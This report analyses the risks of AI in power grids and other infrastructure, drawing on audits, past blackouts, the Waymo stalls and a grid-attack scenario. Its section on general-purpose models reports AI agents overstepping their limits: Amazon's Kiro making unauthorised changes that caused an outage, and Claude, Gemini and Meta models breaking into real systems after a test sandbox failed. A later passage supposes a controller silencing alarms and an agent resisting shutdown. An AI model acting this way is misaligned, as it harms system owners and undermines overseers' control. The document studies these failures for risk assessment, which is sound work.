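Some companies define a system's authority in a contract. Emerald AI sells software that helps data centres reduce demand when the grid is short of power. The company told Utility Dive that utilities send requests through its platform, which turns them into targets a data centre can meet. Both sides agree in advance on the largest reduction, the minimum notice, how often a utility may ask for reductions, and how long they may last. The data centre also sets minimum levels that protect its most important work.

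Emerald AI says that its software does not directly control either party's operations. That may be accurate, but the arrangement is more than advisory if a data centre's own computers follow the targets automatically, because the software is then part of a control loop, whoever formally gives the orders. The agreed limits are a better guide to the risk than whether the software is called advisory, since they cap how much demand one bad target can move. If many data centres used the same software, the relevant limit would be the sum of all their reductions.

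### New York's audit

Companies choose what to announce, so public descriptions are likely to favour successful projects and leave out sensitive or disappointing ones. Regulators have begun to ask for fuller information. Walton (2026) reported in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* that New York's Public Service Commission launched an audit of AI use by gas, water and electric utilities on 17 September 2026.

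The commission ordered utilities to file a complete inventory of their AI uses and disclose their AI policies and procedures, which it plans to judge against widely accepted governance frameworks. Utilities must also give the type of model, such as classical machine learning or generative AI. They must report twice a year and had 60 days, until mid-November, to make their first filings, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026). National Grid said it would supply its inventory.

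Regulators listed many concerns, including hallucinations, misconfiguration, cyberattacks and "functional brittleness". Hallucination is mainly a problem of language models, while the others apply equally to specialised systems. The commission also acknowledged that it was unclear how widely the state's utilities used AI. Outside researchers are unlikely to have a better count than a regulator with legal powers over these companies.

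The requirement to state the model type should make it possible to compare how widely utilities use specialised and general-purpose AI. For safety, though, a system's authority matters more than its type. A utility could truthfully list "machine learning, voltage management" for software that shows an engineer a chart or for software that adjusts equipment automatically. The inventories will be much more useful if they also list what each system can do without approval and how staff can override it.

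The definition of AI could also distort the count. The commission's definition covers any machine-based system that pursues human-defined objectives by making predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence its surroundings. Read literally, this includes the conventional software that has chosen the cheapest generators for decades. ERCOT counts linear regression, which fits a straight line to data, as machine learning. Two utilities with identical software could therefore report very different numbers of AI systems if one read the definition more broadly than the other.

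It can also be unclear whether a system is in use. ERCOT says in its review that it has already deployed machine learning to detect market anomalies, but then describes the price-checking tool as still in development. A researcher who relied on the first statement alone would count one more deployed system than one who read further.

Arizona has taken a gentler approach. The Arizona Corporation Commission's *Commissioner Lea Márquez Peterson Opens Formal Inquiry* (2026) announces an inquiry into AI in energy and water services, which a member of the state's utility regulator opened in March 2026. She asked electricity, gas and larger water companies about uses such as forecasting, storm response and buying equipment, and planned a workshop before the end of the year. The companies need not answer, and the inquiry presents AI mainly as a way to improve service. It could still fill a gap, because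 water companies have published far less about their AI than electricity companies have.

### Reconstructing what a system did

An inventory can record that a utility uses an AI system, but investigators need more detail to explain a particular decision. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand* (Wilden, 2026) cited an expert who thought that most utilities would be unable to trace which information an AI system had used, which actions it had taken and why. This is one person's judgement, so it is not a reliable estimate of how many utilities have the problem. Wilden also reported that uneven results and outputs that nobody can audit are holding back wider use, which suggests that utilities take the problem seriously.

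Reconstructing how a specialised model produced a forecast depends mostly on good records. An investigator would need the input data, the model version and the output. ERCOT saves its forecasts and has archives of operating data. But software retrains the models every day, so the model that produced Tuesday's forecast may no longer exist on Wednesday. ERCOT could save a copy of the model each day or rebuild it from the same ten days of data. Rebuilding it exactly would also require the original software settings and any random numbers used in training.

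With a perfect copy of the forecasting model, investigators could confirm that it produced the same wrong forecast, then change one input at a time to see which mattered most. This could show, for example, that yesterday's temperature pushed the forecast down, but engineers would still have to work out why the model had learned to rely on it. ERCOT hopes that such explanation methods will make operators more willing to trust machine learning.

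An LLM agent leaves a more complicated record, because it may search several documents, write code, run a solver and revise its plan before it recommends anything. A utility would have to save each instruction and tool result, as well as every document as it stood at the time, because somebody might edit a maintenance procedure the next day. The agent's supplier might also replace the underlying model without keeping the old one available. However, an agent's written steps are easier for a person to follow than the numbers inside a neural network, although its explanation may not match the real cause of its choice.

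Missing records weaken every other kind of evidence. If a utility cannot tell whether an operator followed an AI recommendation before an outage, it may blame the operator or the equipment and leave the AI's part out of the incident report. A low number of reported AI failures could therefore reflect poor records as easily as safe systems. Missing records would also make it hard to prove that an AI system had prevented an outage.

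### Where authority may move next

The US government is funding AI that would work closer to the control room. The Department of Energy leads the Genesis Mission, a national programme to speed up research with AI. The mission's grid projects include tools to manage grid operations, speed up connection studies and support operators in real time (Larson, *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, July 2026).

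These three purposes would give AI different amounts of authority. A connection study is a planning document that engineers can check before anyone builds anything. A real-time assistant advises an operator who is under pressure and may have only minutes to verify the advice. "Managing" operations could mean displaying information on another control-room screen or sending instructions to equipment. Government funding shows which of these uses officials want to explore, but research projects often end without producing a tool that operators adopt.

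CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, set up a working group on AI in network operation in 2022 because control rooms were facing too much data, unfamiliar situations and a growing mental load on staff. ERCOT suggests that language models could interpret complicated grid conditions and recommend emergency actions, including which demand to disconnect. This is only an idea so far, and an operator would still make the decision. But operators have the least time to question a recommendation in an emergency, so an assistant could greatly influence their decisions even without formal authority.

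Connection studies will probably change first, because data centres are waiting to connect, the work is slow, and planning mistakes are easier to correct than mistakes in live operation. *Machine Learning Curves* (Walton, 2026), a December article on connection planning, reports that ERCOT has started working with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on machine learning. If tools like these prove reliable, operators will have the software and experience to try similar models in live contingency checks, where a missed danger could matter within minutes.

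## The record of outages, automation failures and attacks

As of early December 2026, no published investigation or news report appears to trace a large infrastructure failure to a specialised AI model. Utilities' records may be incomplete, but a disaster caused by such a model would probably have left some public evidence. In the closest case, which was much smaller, driverless taxis stalled across San Francisco during a power cut in December 2025 and held up emergency crews.

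### What incident databases miss

The AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor are two of the main public collections of AI failures. Both take their cases from news articles, and *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that such databases contain only what somebody has published or volunteered. Developers and operators hold much fuller data about their own systems, but outsiders cannot examine it. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares 1,901 AI incidents with the risks that companies disclose to investors, and acknowledges that relying on the media overrepresents large, English-speaking AI companies. A regional utility's load forecaster gets very little media coverage.

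CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concluded from a workshop that infrastructure companies have well-established ways to share information about cyberattacks but no equivalent for AI failures. They also need clearer guidance on what counts as an AI incident. *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2025), which studies India, links voluntary reporting to missing records of AI incidents in critical infrastructure.

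The databases can also mislead in the other direction, because entries about AI and power grids often concern data centres. OECD's *AI Data Center Power Surge Threatens US Grid Stability and Consumer Costs* (2026) describes a possible future harm from rising demand. OECD's *AI-Induced Power Fluctuations Damage Data Center Infrastructure* (2026) records actual damage that the uneven power use of AI computing caused to data centres' own equipment. Neither entry involves an error by a model that runs infrastructure.

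A little arithmetic gives an idea of what a clean record can rule out. Suppose that specialised systems have run for a total of *N* system-years, that each has a serious failure *f* times a year on average, and that the public hears about a fraction *r* of these failures. If failures are independent, the chance of hearing about none is

$$e^{-fNr}$$

If each system fails at an annual rate *f* and the public hears about a fraction *r* of failures, the chance of no reported failures in *N* system-years falls to 5% when *fNr* is about 3. A record with no reported failures is therefore good evidence against any failure rate above 3/(*Nr*). With 1,000 system-years and full reporting, that limit is 0.3% a year. If the public hears about only one failure in five, it is 1.5%. Nobody has published a reliable value for either *N* or *r*, although New York's new inventories should help in estimating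 *N*.

Under-reporting matters less for the largest failures. A utility can keep quiet about a bad forecast, but it cannot hide a blackout that affects a million people, and official investigators will look for the cause. The lack of reported catastrophes is therefore fairly good evidence that specialised AI has not yet caused one, but the record is poor evidence about smaller failures. Operators have also mostly used AI to advise people so far, so the record provides little evidence about closed-loop control, in which AI operates equipment directly.

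### A ground stop without an AI cause

People may also blame AI for failures it did not cause. On 13 November 2026, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped flights nationwide after radar and communications became unstable at 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude traffic. *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026) reports that the trouble began at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time and traffic resumed at 8:15 p.m.

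Suspicion over the ground stop quickly fell on SMART, an $875 million AI system that the FAA was introducing to predict air traffic problems. House Democrats had asked for an audit of it a month earlier. Officials and the system's developer denied any link. *Questions swirl around FAA's new SMART AI system* (Ortutay and Funk, 2026) explains that SMART is advisory. A team near Washington sends its recommendations to a command centre, which passes them to controllers to consider.

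The FAA's administrator gave Congress a more ordinary explanation on 1 December, according to the Associated Press article *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026). Technicians had tried and failed to install a router in El Dorado, Arkansas, in October. On 13 November a technician forced the installation through despite a flaw in the fibre-optic line, and the router overwhelmed the network with messages. The network's maintenance contractor said two types of router were incompatible. Neither account involves AI, and the failure fits Perrow's description of a small fault spreading through a complex, tightly coupled system.

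### Driverless taxis in a power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports that more than 1,500 Waymo taxis stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes. Waymo's software is a specialised AI system that only drives cars, and it does so in a closed loop.

Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. The company's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but sometimes asked remote staff to confirm that a choice was safe. With so many lights out at once, requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, and some cars sat waiting in already congested streets.

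This can happen abruptly. Suppose staff can answer 100 requests a minute from self-driving cars and usually receive 20, so no car waits. If a power cut raises the number to 150, the queue grows by 50 every minute. After 20 minutes, 1,000 cars are waiting and the next one to ask will wait ten minutes, even though every car may be working as designed.

Workers had to retrieve stalled taxis by hand at least 63 times. At least three taxis directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires. One of those fires was the substation fire that had caused the power cut. The power cut had disrupted the roads, and that disruption obstructed the response to the fire. This is a small example of the cross-sector effects that Thapa and colleagues found hard to document.

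The safety researcher Philip Koopman said in Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage* that self-driving systems often stop and ask for help when uncertain, but that the number of cars had overwhelmed the capacity to respond. Stanford CIS noted that some taxis were blocking one another, so staff might have needed to move them in a particular order. A system that treats every car as independent would struggle to work out that order. The power cut also knocked out mobile phone networks. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warned that hundreds of frozen cars could obstruct an evacuation after an earthquake or flood.

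This was a common-mode failure, since every car ran the same software and met the same unusual conditions. But the AI did not cause the power cut, and Waymo attributes most of the gridlock to the failed traffic lights. Nobody has published an estimate of how much worse the taxis made the gridlock. Waymo declined to tell the city how long its cars had blocked traffic or how many remote staff it had for each car.

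The failure was largely in the human check. This is a difficulty for plans to control grid AI by requiring approval for risky steps, because requests for approval will bunch together in an emergency, when staff are busiest. Waymo responded by giving all its cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively. The cars had stalled together because they shared software, which also allowed the company to update them all at once.

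### The blackout of August 2003

Conventional automation has a much longer record than AI and provides the nearest comparison for larger failures. The 2003 North American blackout is an especially useful example because the US and Canadian governments investigated it in detail.

The trouble began at 2:14 p.m., when alarm software in the control room of FirstEnergy, a utility in northern Ohio, stopped working without alerting the operators. Between 3:05 and 3:41, three high-voltage lines sagged into overgrown trees and disconnected, although none was carrying more than its rated limit. Operators saw no alarms and did not realise for more than an hour that the grid was in danger. They received worrying phone calls from outside but took the lack of alarms as evidence that nothing serious was wrong.

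The regional coordinator should have provided a second check, but a technician had turned off the automatic runs of its state estimator to correct an error and forgotten to turn them back on. For much of the afternoon, the coordinator had no reliable picture of the grid either.

At 4:05 p.m., a relay automatically disconnected another major line, although no tree had touched this one. The line was overloaded, and its high current and low voltage triggered the relay as a short circuit would. The cascade then spread across eight US states and Ontario in about seven minutes, cutting off some 50 million people and 61,800 megawatts of demand. The official investigation put the cost in the United States at between $4 billion and $10 billion. *Lights Out* (Anderson and Bell, 2012) estimated that the blackout led to about 90 additional deaths in New York City.

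Automation contributed to the disaster. The alarm failure hid the problem from people while they still had time to act, and the relays then spread it faster than people could respond. However, the relays also protected generators and lines from damage, which made it easier to restore power. The investigators calculated that disconnecting 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the fourth line failed could have prevented the wider blackout. That is about 2.4% of the demand eventually lost.

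The alarm failure is a good precedent for a learned contingency checker that misses a dangerous outage. In both cases, operators see a normal screen and have no reason to intervene. Better AI would not necessarily have helped, because a model that relied on the coordinator's idle state estimator would have used out-of-date data about the grid.

Engineers eventually traced the alarm failure to a race condition, in which two parts of a program change the same data at almost the same moment. Kevin Poulsen reported in *Tracking the blackout bug* (2004) that the software had run for more than three million hours, or over 340 years, without triggering it. That long record had not shown that the software was safe. Once the engineers found the bug, they could correct it and explain why the correction worked. A learned model's mistake may have no single faulty instruction to correct. Engineers can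 retrain the model on the case it got wrong, but they then have to check that retraining has not made it worse on other cases.

### The flash crash of May 2010

The 2003 blackout started with software that had stopped working, whereas the programs involved in the stock market crash of 6 May 2010 mostly followed their instructions.

At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began using an automated program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, that were bets on the value of the S&P 500 share index. US regulators later reported that the program aimed to sell at a rate equal to 9% of the trading in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. The sale took about 20 minutes. In another large sale within the previous 12 months, the company had used both manual trading and programs that considered price, and had taken more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts.

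High-frequency traders, whose programs can buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts. They soon wanted to sell them and began trading rapidly with one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. The selling program sold faster as this trading raised the volume. It would sell 1,800 contracts a minute when total trading was 20,000 a minute, and 9,000 when it was 100,000, even if the increase came only from other programs passing contracts back and forth and no new buyers had arrived.

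The Dow Jones index fell by about 1,000 points, or 9%, before recovering most of the loss. A few shares traded for a penny and others for $100,000. An automatic safeguard paused trading in the futures contract for five seconds, and the contract's price then began to recover. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% above or below their pre-crash levels.

The causes remain somewhat disputed. In 2015, US prosecutors accused a British trader, Navinder Sarao, of contributing to the crash by placing large orders he intended to cancel, with help from an automated program. He later pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing deceptive orders. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) found that high-frequency traders did not start the crash but made prices more volatile during it.

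The selling program resembles the traffic controller that parked cars on a ramp to keep average speed high. The program's designers used trading volume as a proxy for the market's ability to absorb a sale, but other programs could raise the volume without improving that ability. On a grid, a controller might treat a neighbour's falling line flows as a sign of spare capacity when another controller's temporary action had caused the fall.

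The rule also failed because it ignored prices. A more capable program might have stopped selling, so the crash does not show that adding intelligence to automation makes it more dangerous. Regulators could state the faulty rule in a sentence, whereas a neural network might follow a similar rule that nobody had written down. A grid would also recover less easily than a market, because exchanges can cancel bad trades but grid operators would have to repair or replace a burnt-out transformer.

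### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power within moments. The following March, ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European transmission operators, published the findings of a 49-member expert panel. The panel found no single cause. Its explanation centres on excessively high voltage and includes no failure of an AI system.

Voltage tends to rise when high-voltage lines carry less power. Grid operators can lower it with equipment that absorbs reactive power, including large coils called shunt reactors. That morning, operators damped unusual oscillations in the European grid. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) explains that their measures also raised voltage, though it stayed within the permitted range. They had disconnected some reactors when voltage was low during the oscillations. At 12:32, only about 58% of the reactors' capacity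 was connected, and staff had to switch the rest on by hand.

The collapse left no time for that.

| Time on 28 April | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 megawatts of generation disconnect in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 megawatts disconnect in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 megawatts disconnect across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of the European grid |
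| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines from Spain to France and Morocco disconnect |

The sequence took 24 seconds. The three losses of generation totalled 2,010 megawatts, less than 8% of the 25,638 megawatts of demand that Spain lost, according to Digital Substation. Portugal lost another 5,900. Restoration took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain.

Several simple automatic rules made the problem worse. Many wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. A hypothetical plant that absorbed 20 units while producing 100 megawatts would absorb only 10 after its output fell to 50. It would then do less to lower the voltage just as reduced flows on the lines pushed it up. Protection systems automatically disconnected other generators, which removed still more absorption. Many of the protection settings did not meet the official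 requirements or did not suit the grid.

Emergency systems then disconnected customers automatically, which usually helps when a grid has lost generation. Disconnection could not stop this blackout because the problem was overvoltage, and reducing the load on lines can raise voltage further. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* calls it the first blackout in the continental European grid to involve cascading generator disconnections and rising voltage. A controller trained on earlier European blackouts would therefore have had no example of this kind of failure, and might have learned that disconnecting customers was always safe. The engineers who designed the conventional emergency plans had not prepared for it either.

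The blackout is also an argument for faster control. Software that watched voltage over a wide area could have connected the remaining reactors before the first generators disconnected, which people switching them by hand were too slow to do. A simple automatic rule might have been enough. The panel recommends better voltage control and monitoring, and ENTSO-E says the necessary technology already exists.

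In a smaller event in July 2026, data centres in northern Virginia switched to backup power almost simultaneously after a power line failed near Washington (Сизов, 2026, *Обвалена лінія електропередач*). Demand fell by about 3.1 gigawatts in roughly 30 seconds, and the grid took more than ten minutes to settle. Nobody lost power, but lights flickered across the region. The event shows that separately owned equipment can fail in unison without a common AI model if it responds automatically to the same disturbance in much the same way.

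### General-purpose models in outages and attacks

At least one reported outage involved an AI agent changing a working system. OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026) reports that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, made unauthorised changes that led to a 13-hour disruption in December 2025. Amazon attributed the outage to user error. Both explanations may be right, since somebody had to give the agent enough access to make the changes. The OECD's monitor classifies the incident as a disruption of critical infrastructure, but it mainly affected a service that customers use to manage their costs, so it was much less serious than a blackout.

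General-purpose AI may also have contributed indirectly to a series of outages in November 2026. *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) relays a report that bank executives and National Security Agency officials blamed the outages on hurried software updates. AI models were finding serious security flaws, so organisations tried to install many fixes at once and overwhelmed their systems. If so, the updates were the immediate cause of the outages, and the headline overstates how directly AI caused them.

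The evidence for this explanation varies between the outages. *Homeland Security chief floats AI as the cause of outages* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that an FBI official traced the disruption at JPMorgan Chase to a software release earlier the same day, which would fit this explanation. Microsoft blamed a bug introduced in July, heavier network traffic and reduced server capacity, and ruled out AI agents. The AI critic Gary Marcus doubted that companies were being fully candid, but he offered only an intuition about AI's role.

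Attackers have also begun using AI against operational technology. In August 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and other US agencies warned of an "active threat" to Siemens industrial controllers, the small computers that run equipment such as pumps. *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026) reports that unidentified attackers were using AI-generated scripts to study potential targets and develop their capabilities. The agencies said that exploiting the controllers could damage equipment and cause safety incidents. Their warning is good evidence that attackers are using AI to prepare, but not that AI has already caused such damage.

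This evidence is distinct from the wider rise in attacks on infrastructure. *What we know so far about the hacking campaign* (Jones, 2026) describes attacks on US water systems that investigators suspect Iran-linked groups carried out. *A Cyberattack That Will Live in Infamy*, an opinion article in the Washington Free Beacon, says that Iranian hackers shut down a British power plant for several days at about the same time. It calls the plant relatively minor and the method of entry relatively unsophisticated. Neither account establishes that the attackers needed AI.

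Simple attacks that succeed without AI make its contribution harder to measure. But if some plants are so poorly protected that basic methods work, AI could increase the number of attacks just by helping less skilled people carry them out. *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) argues that AI is already making old weaknesses in utilities more dangerous, but *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks* (McDonnell, 2026) reported in March that the US grid had so far avoided a large-scale breach.

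In other 2026 cases, AI models entered real systems without an attacker directing them. Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to conceal their actions.

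Other companies had similar accidents. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) reported one, and The Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026) described another. These accidents were worrying because the barriers around the tests failed and the models attacked real targets. The models' skill at breaking into computers was not surprising, since the companies were testing that ability.

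A similar configuration error could affect specialised AI. If engineers connected a reinforcement-learning controller to a live grid, thinking it was a simulator, the controller would start operating real switches. It could cause a blackout, and it would have no way to consider evidence that the grid was real. But it could not search for other networks or write software to enter them. Claude, Gemini and Meta's model could adapt to computers that nobody had prepared for them, so a failed barrier could have much wider consequences.

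These cases are closer to loss of control than anything in the record of specialised AI, but they fall well short of people permanently losing the ability to stop a system. None is known to have caused a loss of power or water. General-purpose models have more reported incidents, but the counts are not a measure of relative risk, because people use these models far more widely, and test them for dangerous behaviour and write about them much more often.

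### How large a catastrophic grid attack would be

The attacks on record are far smaller than the worst scenarios people discuss. *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, a report from the AI governance research institute GovAI, examines an AI-enabled attack that causes $100 billion in economic damage. It estimates that such an attack would have to cut power to about 100 million people for roughly a week. That would be about 10,000 times as disruptive as any recorded cyberattack on a grid.

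Multiplying the number of people by the number of days is a rough way to check this. The table uses the 2015 cyberattack on Ukrainian electricity companies, one of the best-documented attacks on a grid. It assumes the 2003 blackout left people without power for one day on average, and uses the longest restoration time for the Iberian blackout.

| Event | People affected | Time without power | Approximate person-days |
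|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack in Ukraine, 2015 | 225,000 customers | Up to 6 hours | At most 56,000 customer-days |
| Iberian blackout, 2025 | About 55 million | Up to 16 hours | Less than 40 million |
| North American blackout, 2003 | About 50 million | About a day | 50 million |
| GovAI's scenario | 100 million | A week | 700 million |

One customer may be a whole household, so counts of customers and people are not directly comparable, but the scenario is still roughly 10,000 times larger than the Ukrainian attack. The 2003 blackout was around 900 times larger. So far, accidents involving conventional automation and human error have caused far more disruption than cyberattacks on grids, with or without AI.

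GovAI's cost estimate, which works out at about $140 per person per day, also looks reasonable. The 2003 blackout cost roughly $100 to $250 for each of the 40 million or so Americans who lost power, most of them for about a day.

GovAI considered attacks that physically damage important equipment and attacks that start a cascading blackout and keep the grid from recovering. It found no single technical obstacle that AI could remove to make either kind possible. The main constraint appears to be the ability to coordinate many different skills against dozens or hundreds of targets. A specialised model that identified vulnerable lines would therefore provide only a small part of what an attacker needs. A general-purpose agent could help with more of the work, but it would still have to sustain a large operation while defenders responded.

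GovAI acknowledges that some leading states may already be able to carry out a $100 billion grid attack. Fear of retaliation or escalation seems to deter them outside wartime, so it is unclear how much AI assistance would change the risk from them. Less skilled groups might be more easily tempted, but an AI system that enabled them to mount such an attack would probably create more serious dangers in other fields too.

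GovAI therefore concludes that the $100 billion scenario is a poor trigger for costly precautions designed specifically for it. An attack causing $10 billion in damage appears considerably easier, and GovAI suggests that the ability to enable one may be a more useful warning threshold. The upper estimate of what the 2003 blackout cost the United States is also $10 billion.

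## Official risk assessments and expert judgement

GovAI began with a fixed amount of damage and worked backwards to the attack that would cause it. Official assessors more often begin with a particular use of AI and judge how bad a failure would be. They have produced ratings, categories and legal rules, but few probabilities.

### Idaho's ratings of grid AI

Idaho National Laboratory, a US government laboratory known for its work on nuclear power and the security of industrial controls, has published some of the most detailed ratings. Its *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey et al., 2025) assesses eleven uses of AI in electricity transmission and distribution.

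For each use, Stewart and colleagues considered ten kinds of attack from a list by OWASP, a non-profit group that catalogues software vulnerabilities. An attacker might feed a model false data, corrupt its training, steal it or change its output on the way to the control room. They judged the consequences by nine criteria: the size and length of an outage, physical safety, damage to equipment, privacy, loss of critical data, cost, the grid's reliability record, customer satisfaction, and how hard it would be for people to reason about the system. They then colour-coded each use from green (lowest consequence) to red (highest). The table shows their four worked examples.

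| Use of AI | What false data could do | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting which equipment needs maintenance | Cause early or missed repairs | Green: lowest |
| Validating models and managing their shared data | Lead staff to accept a bad model or reject a good one | Yellow: moderate |
| Locating faults | Hide the true location and delay restoration | Orange: moderate to high |
| Controlling the grid autonomously | Split the grid or reconnect a line at the wrong moment | Red: highest |

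The ratings rise with the AI's influence over live equipment, regardless of how general the AI is. OWASP's list covers machine learning in general, although Stewart and colleagues sometimes call it a list of LLM vulnerabilities. A small neural network and a language model in the same job would therefore start with the same rating. Stewart and colleagues associate generative AI mainly with office work such as billing and customer service, where they see little operational risk but more danger to customers' data.

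The Idaho scale measures only consequences, so a red rating does not mean that an accident is likely. In a hypothetical example, an autonomous controller that causes a $1 billion blackout once in a thousand years has an expected harm of $1 million a year. A maintenance model that makes ten mistakes a year, each costing $200,000, has an expected harm of $2 million a year, despite its green rating. The Idaho ratings are therefore more useful for comparing worst plausible accidents than expected yearly harm.

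The ratings also depend heavily on judgement. Stewart and colleagues give no formula for turning nine criteria into one colour, and they warn that a use they rate moderate could be high in another utility's system. They concentrate on tampering, so the colours may reflect ordinary errors less well.

### The cost of doing without AI

Stewart and colleagues also rated the consequences of not using AI, which few risk assessments do. They rated these consequences as high for fault detection, because manual searches may not keep up when a storm damages many lines at once. They rated them as moderate for autonomous control and outage management, and low for predictive maintenance.

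The two sets of ratings suggest that the case for AI is stronger for finding faults than for controlling the grid. Using AI to find faults offers a larger benefit than autonomous control, which has only a moderate benefit and the most serious potential consequences. But the ratings are too rough to settle a close decision. For example, Stewart and colleagues rated the consequence of doing without predictive maintenance as low, although they say it could lead to catastrophic equipment failures.

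They recommend introducing AI in stages. A utility would first run the system alongside its staff without acting on the output, then let it make recommendations for people to approve, and only later allow it to act alone on specific functions. For example, a utility might take that last step only if 99% of the system's recommendations were correct during the trial.

That test would be too weak for a fast controller. A system that makes a decision every five minutes makes 288 a day, so at 99% accuracy it would make about three mistakes a day. Most might be harmless, but a trial of a few months might not include an emergency. A better test would count dangerous mistakes separately and include simulated emergencies, in line with Idaho's own emphasis on consequences.

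### Which AI belongs near the equipment

In December 2025, nine security agencies from seven countries came closer to comparing specialised AI with language models. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, wrote *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) with partners including the NSA and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The document uses a standard model that divides an industrial network into levels. Level 0 contains sensors and the devices that move equipment, level 1 contains local controllers, and levels 2 and 3 contain the systems that supervise a process or a whole site. Levels 4 and 5 are business networks.

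The agencies place predictive machine learning mostly at levels 0 to 3 and language models mostly at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from equipment at the lower levels. Some modern level 1 controllers already run small pretrained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or help keep equipment in a safe state. Specialised AI is therefore typically closer to the machinery, where an error can directly cause physical effects.

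The agencies are more doubtful about the reliability of language models. Because these models can invent plausible but false information, the agencies conclude that the models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". They are also cautious about other AI, advising operators to limit any AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved. They mention a greater risk of cascading failure when AI links actions more tightly, which was Perrow's concern about automation.

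If utilities follow this advice, specialised systems could cause most of the physical accidents that result from AI errors, because language models would rarely be used where their errors could cause such accidents. This would not show that a specialised system is more dangerous than a language model in the same job. The agencies' judgement suggests that the language model would be more dangerous, at least for safety decisions.

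The CSET workshop on infrastructure, held in June 2024, reached a similar view. Its participants came from government, industry, universities, think tanks and five sectors: energy, water, finance, communications and information technology. Crichton, Ji and colleagues (2024) reported in *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI* that generative AI can be harder to manage than older machine learning because its behaviour is less predictable, its outputs are harder to explain, and nobody can test every input it might receive. The government reports they reviewed before the workshop contained no explicit example of generative AI in operational technology.

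The workshop discussed how testing a system that controls physical equipment can be too expensive, or even technically impossible. This problem applies whatever kind of AI the system contains, including specialised AI. Crichton and colleagues also observed that regulated companies are used to rules that a system either meets or fails, whereas an AI model's output is probabilistic. For example, an inspector can confirm that a breaker opens at a set current, but if a fault-detecting network recognises 99.5% of test faults, somebody has to decide whether that is enough.

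The workshop is limited as evidence because the discussion focused on security, general-purpose models have improved greatly since 2024, and Microsoft, which sells generative AI, helped pay for it. Crichton and colleagues also found that it was often unclear from official reports whether a system was generative or traditional. New York's audit of utilities should help provide this information.

### Risk categories and unfinished guidance

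The US Energy Department had already published a first assessment in April 2024. US Department of Energy's *DOE Delivers Initial Risk Assessment on Artificial Intelligence for Critical Energy Infrastructure* (2024) announced it as a summary of both benefits and risks. According to Industrial Cyber's *US DOE rolls out initial assessment report on AI benefits and risks*, the department identified ten broad groups of applications and four categories of risk:

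- Unintentional failures of AI.
- Attacks on AI systems.
- Hostile uses of AI.
- Compromise of the AI software supply chain.

These categories sort risks by cause, not size. Both specialised and general-purpose systems can fail by accident, be attacked or arrive with compromised software. Hostile use threatens even a utility that bans language models from its control room, because attackers can still use them.

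There is no separate category for AI that pursues its own goals, so a controller that learned to silence an alarm instead of fixing an overload would count as an unintentional failure. This makes sense for current grid controllers, whose faults come from their reward and training, but it would also put a misplaced decimal point in the same category as an agent that resists shutdown.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US agency that writes widely used technical guidance, is working on more practical advice. In April 2026, it announced in *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) that it would develop a profile on AI in critical infrastructure, a version of its general AI risk framework adapted to these sectors. It appears not to have released a draft by early December.

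The planned profile covers both kinds of AI. Sheh and Stanley's examples include agents that respond to cyberattacks, systems that monitor industrial plants, and models that combine physics with machine learning to keep a system stable. They want the profile to address infrastructure's need for deterministic behaviour, where the same input always gives the same output. A frozen neural network can usually meet that requirement, whereas developers normally build some randomness into language models' answers. But a deterministic model can still be wrong, and a grid foundation model that misjudges a new power line will make the same mistake every time.

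Sheh and Stanley also list fail-safe operation and graceful degradation, in which a system loses performance gradually as conditions worsen. Both would address the weaknesses of specialised models more directly, since simulated controllers and grid models often did worst in unfamiliar conditions and gave no warning.

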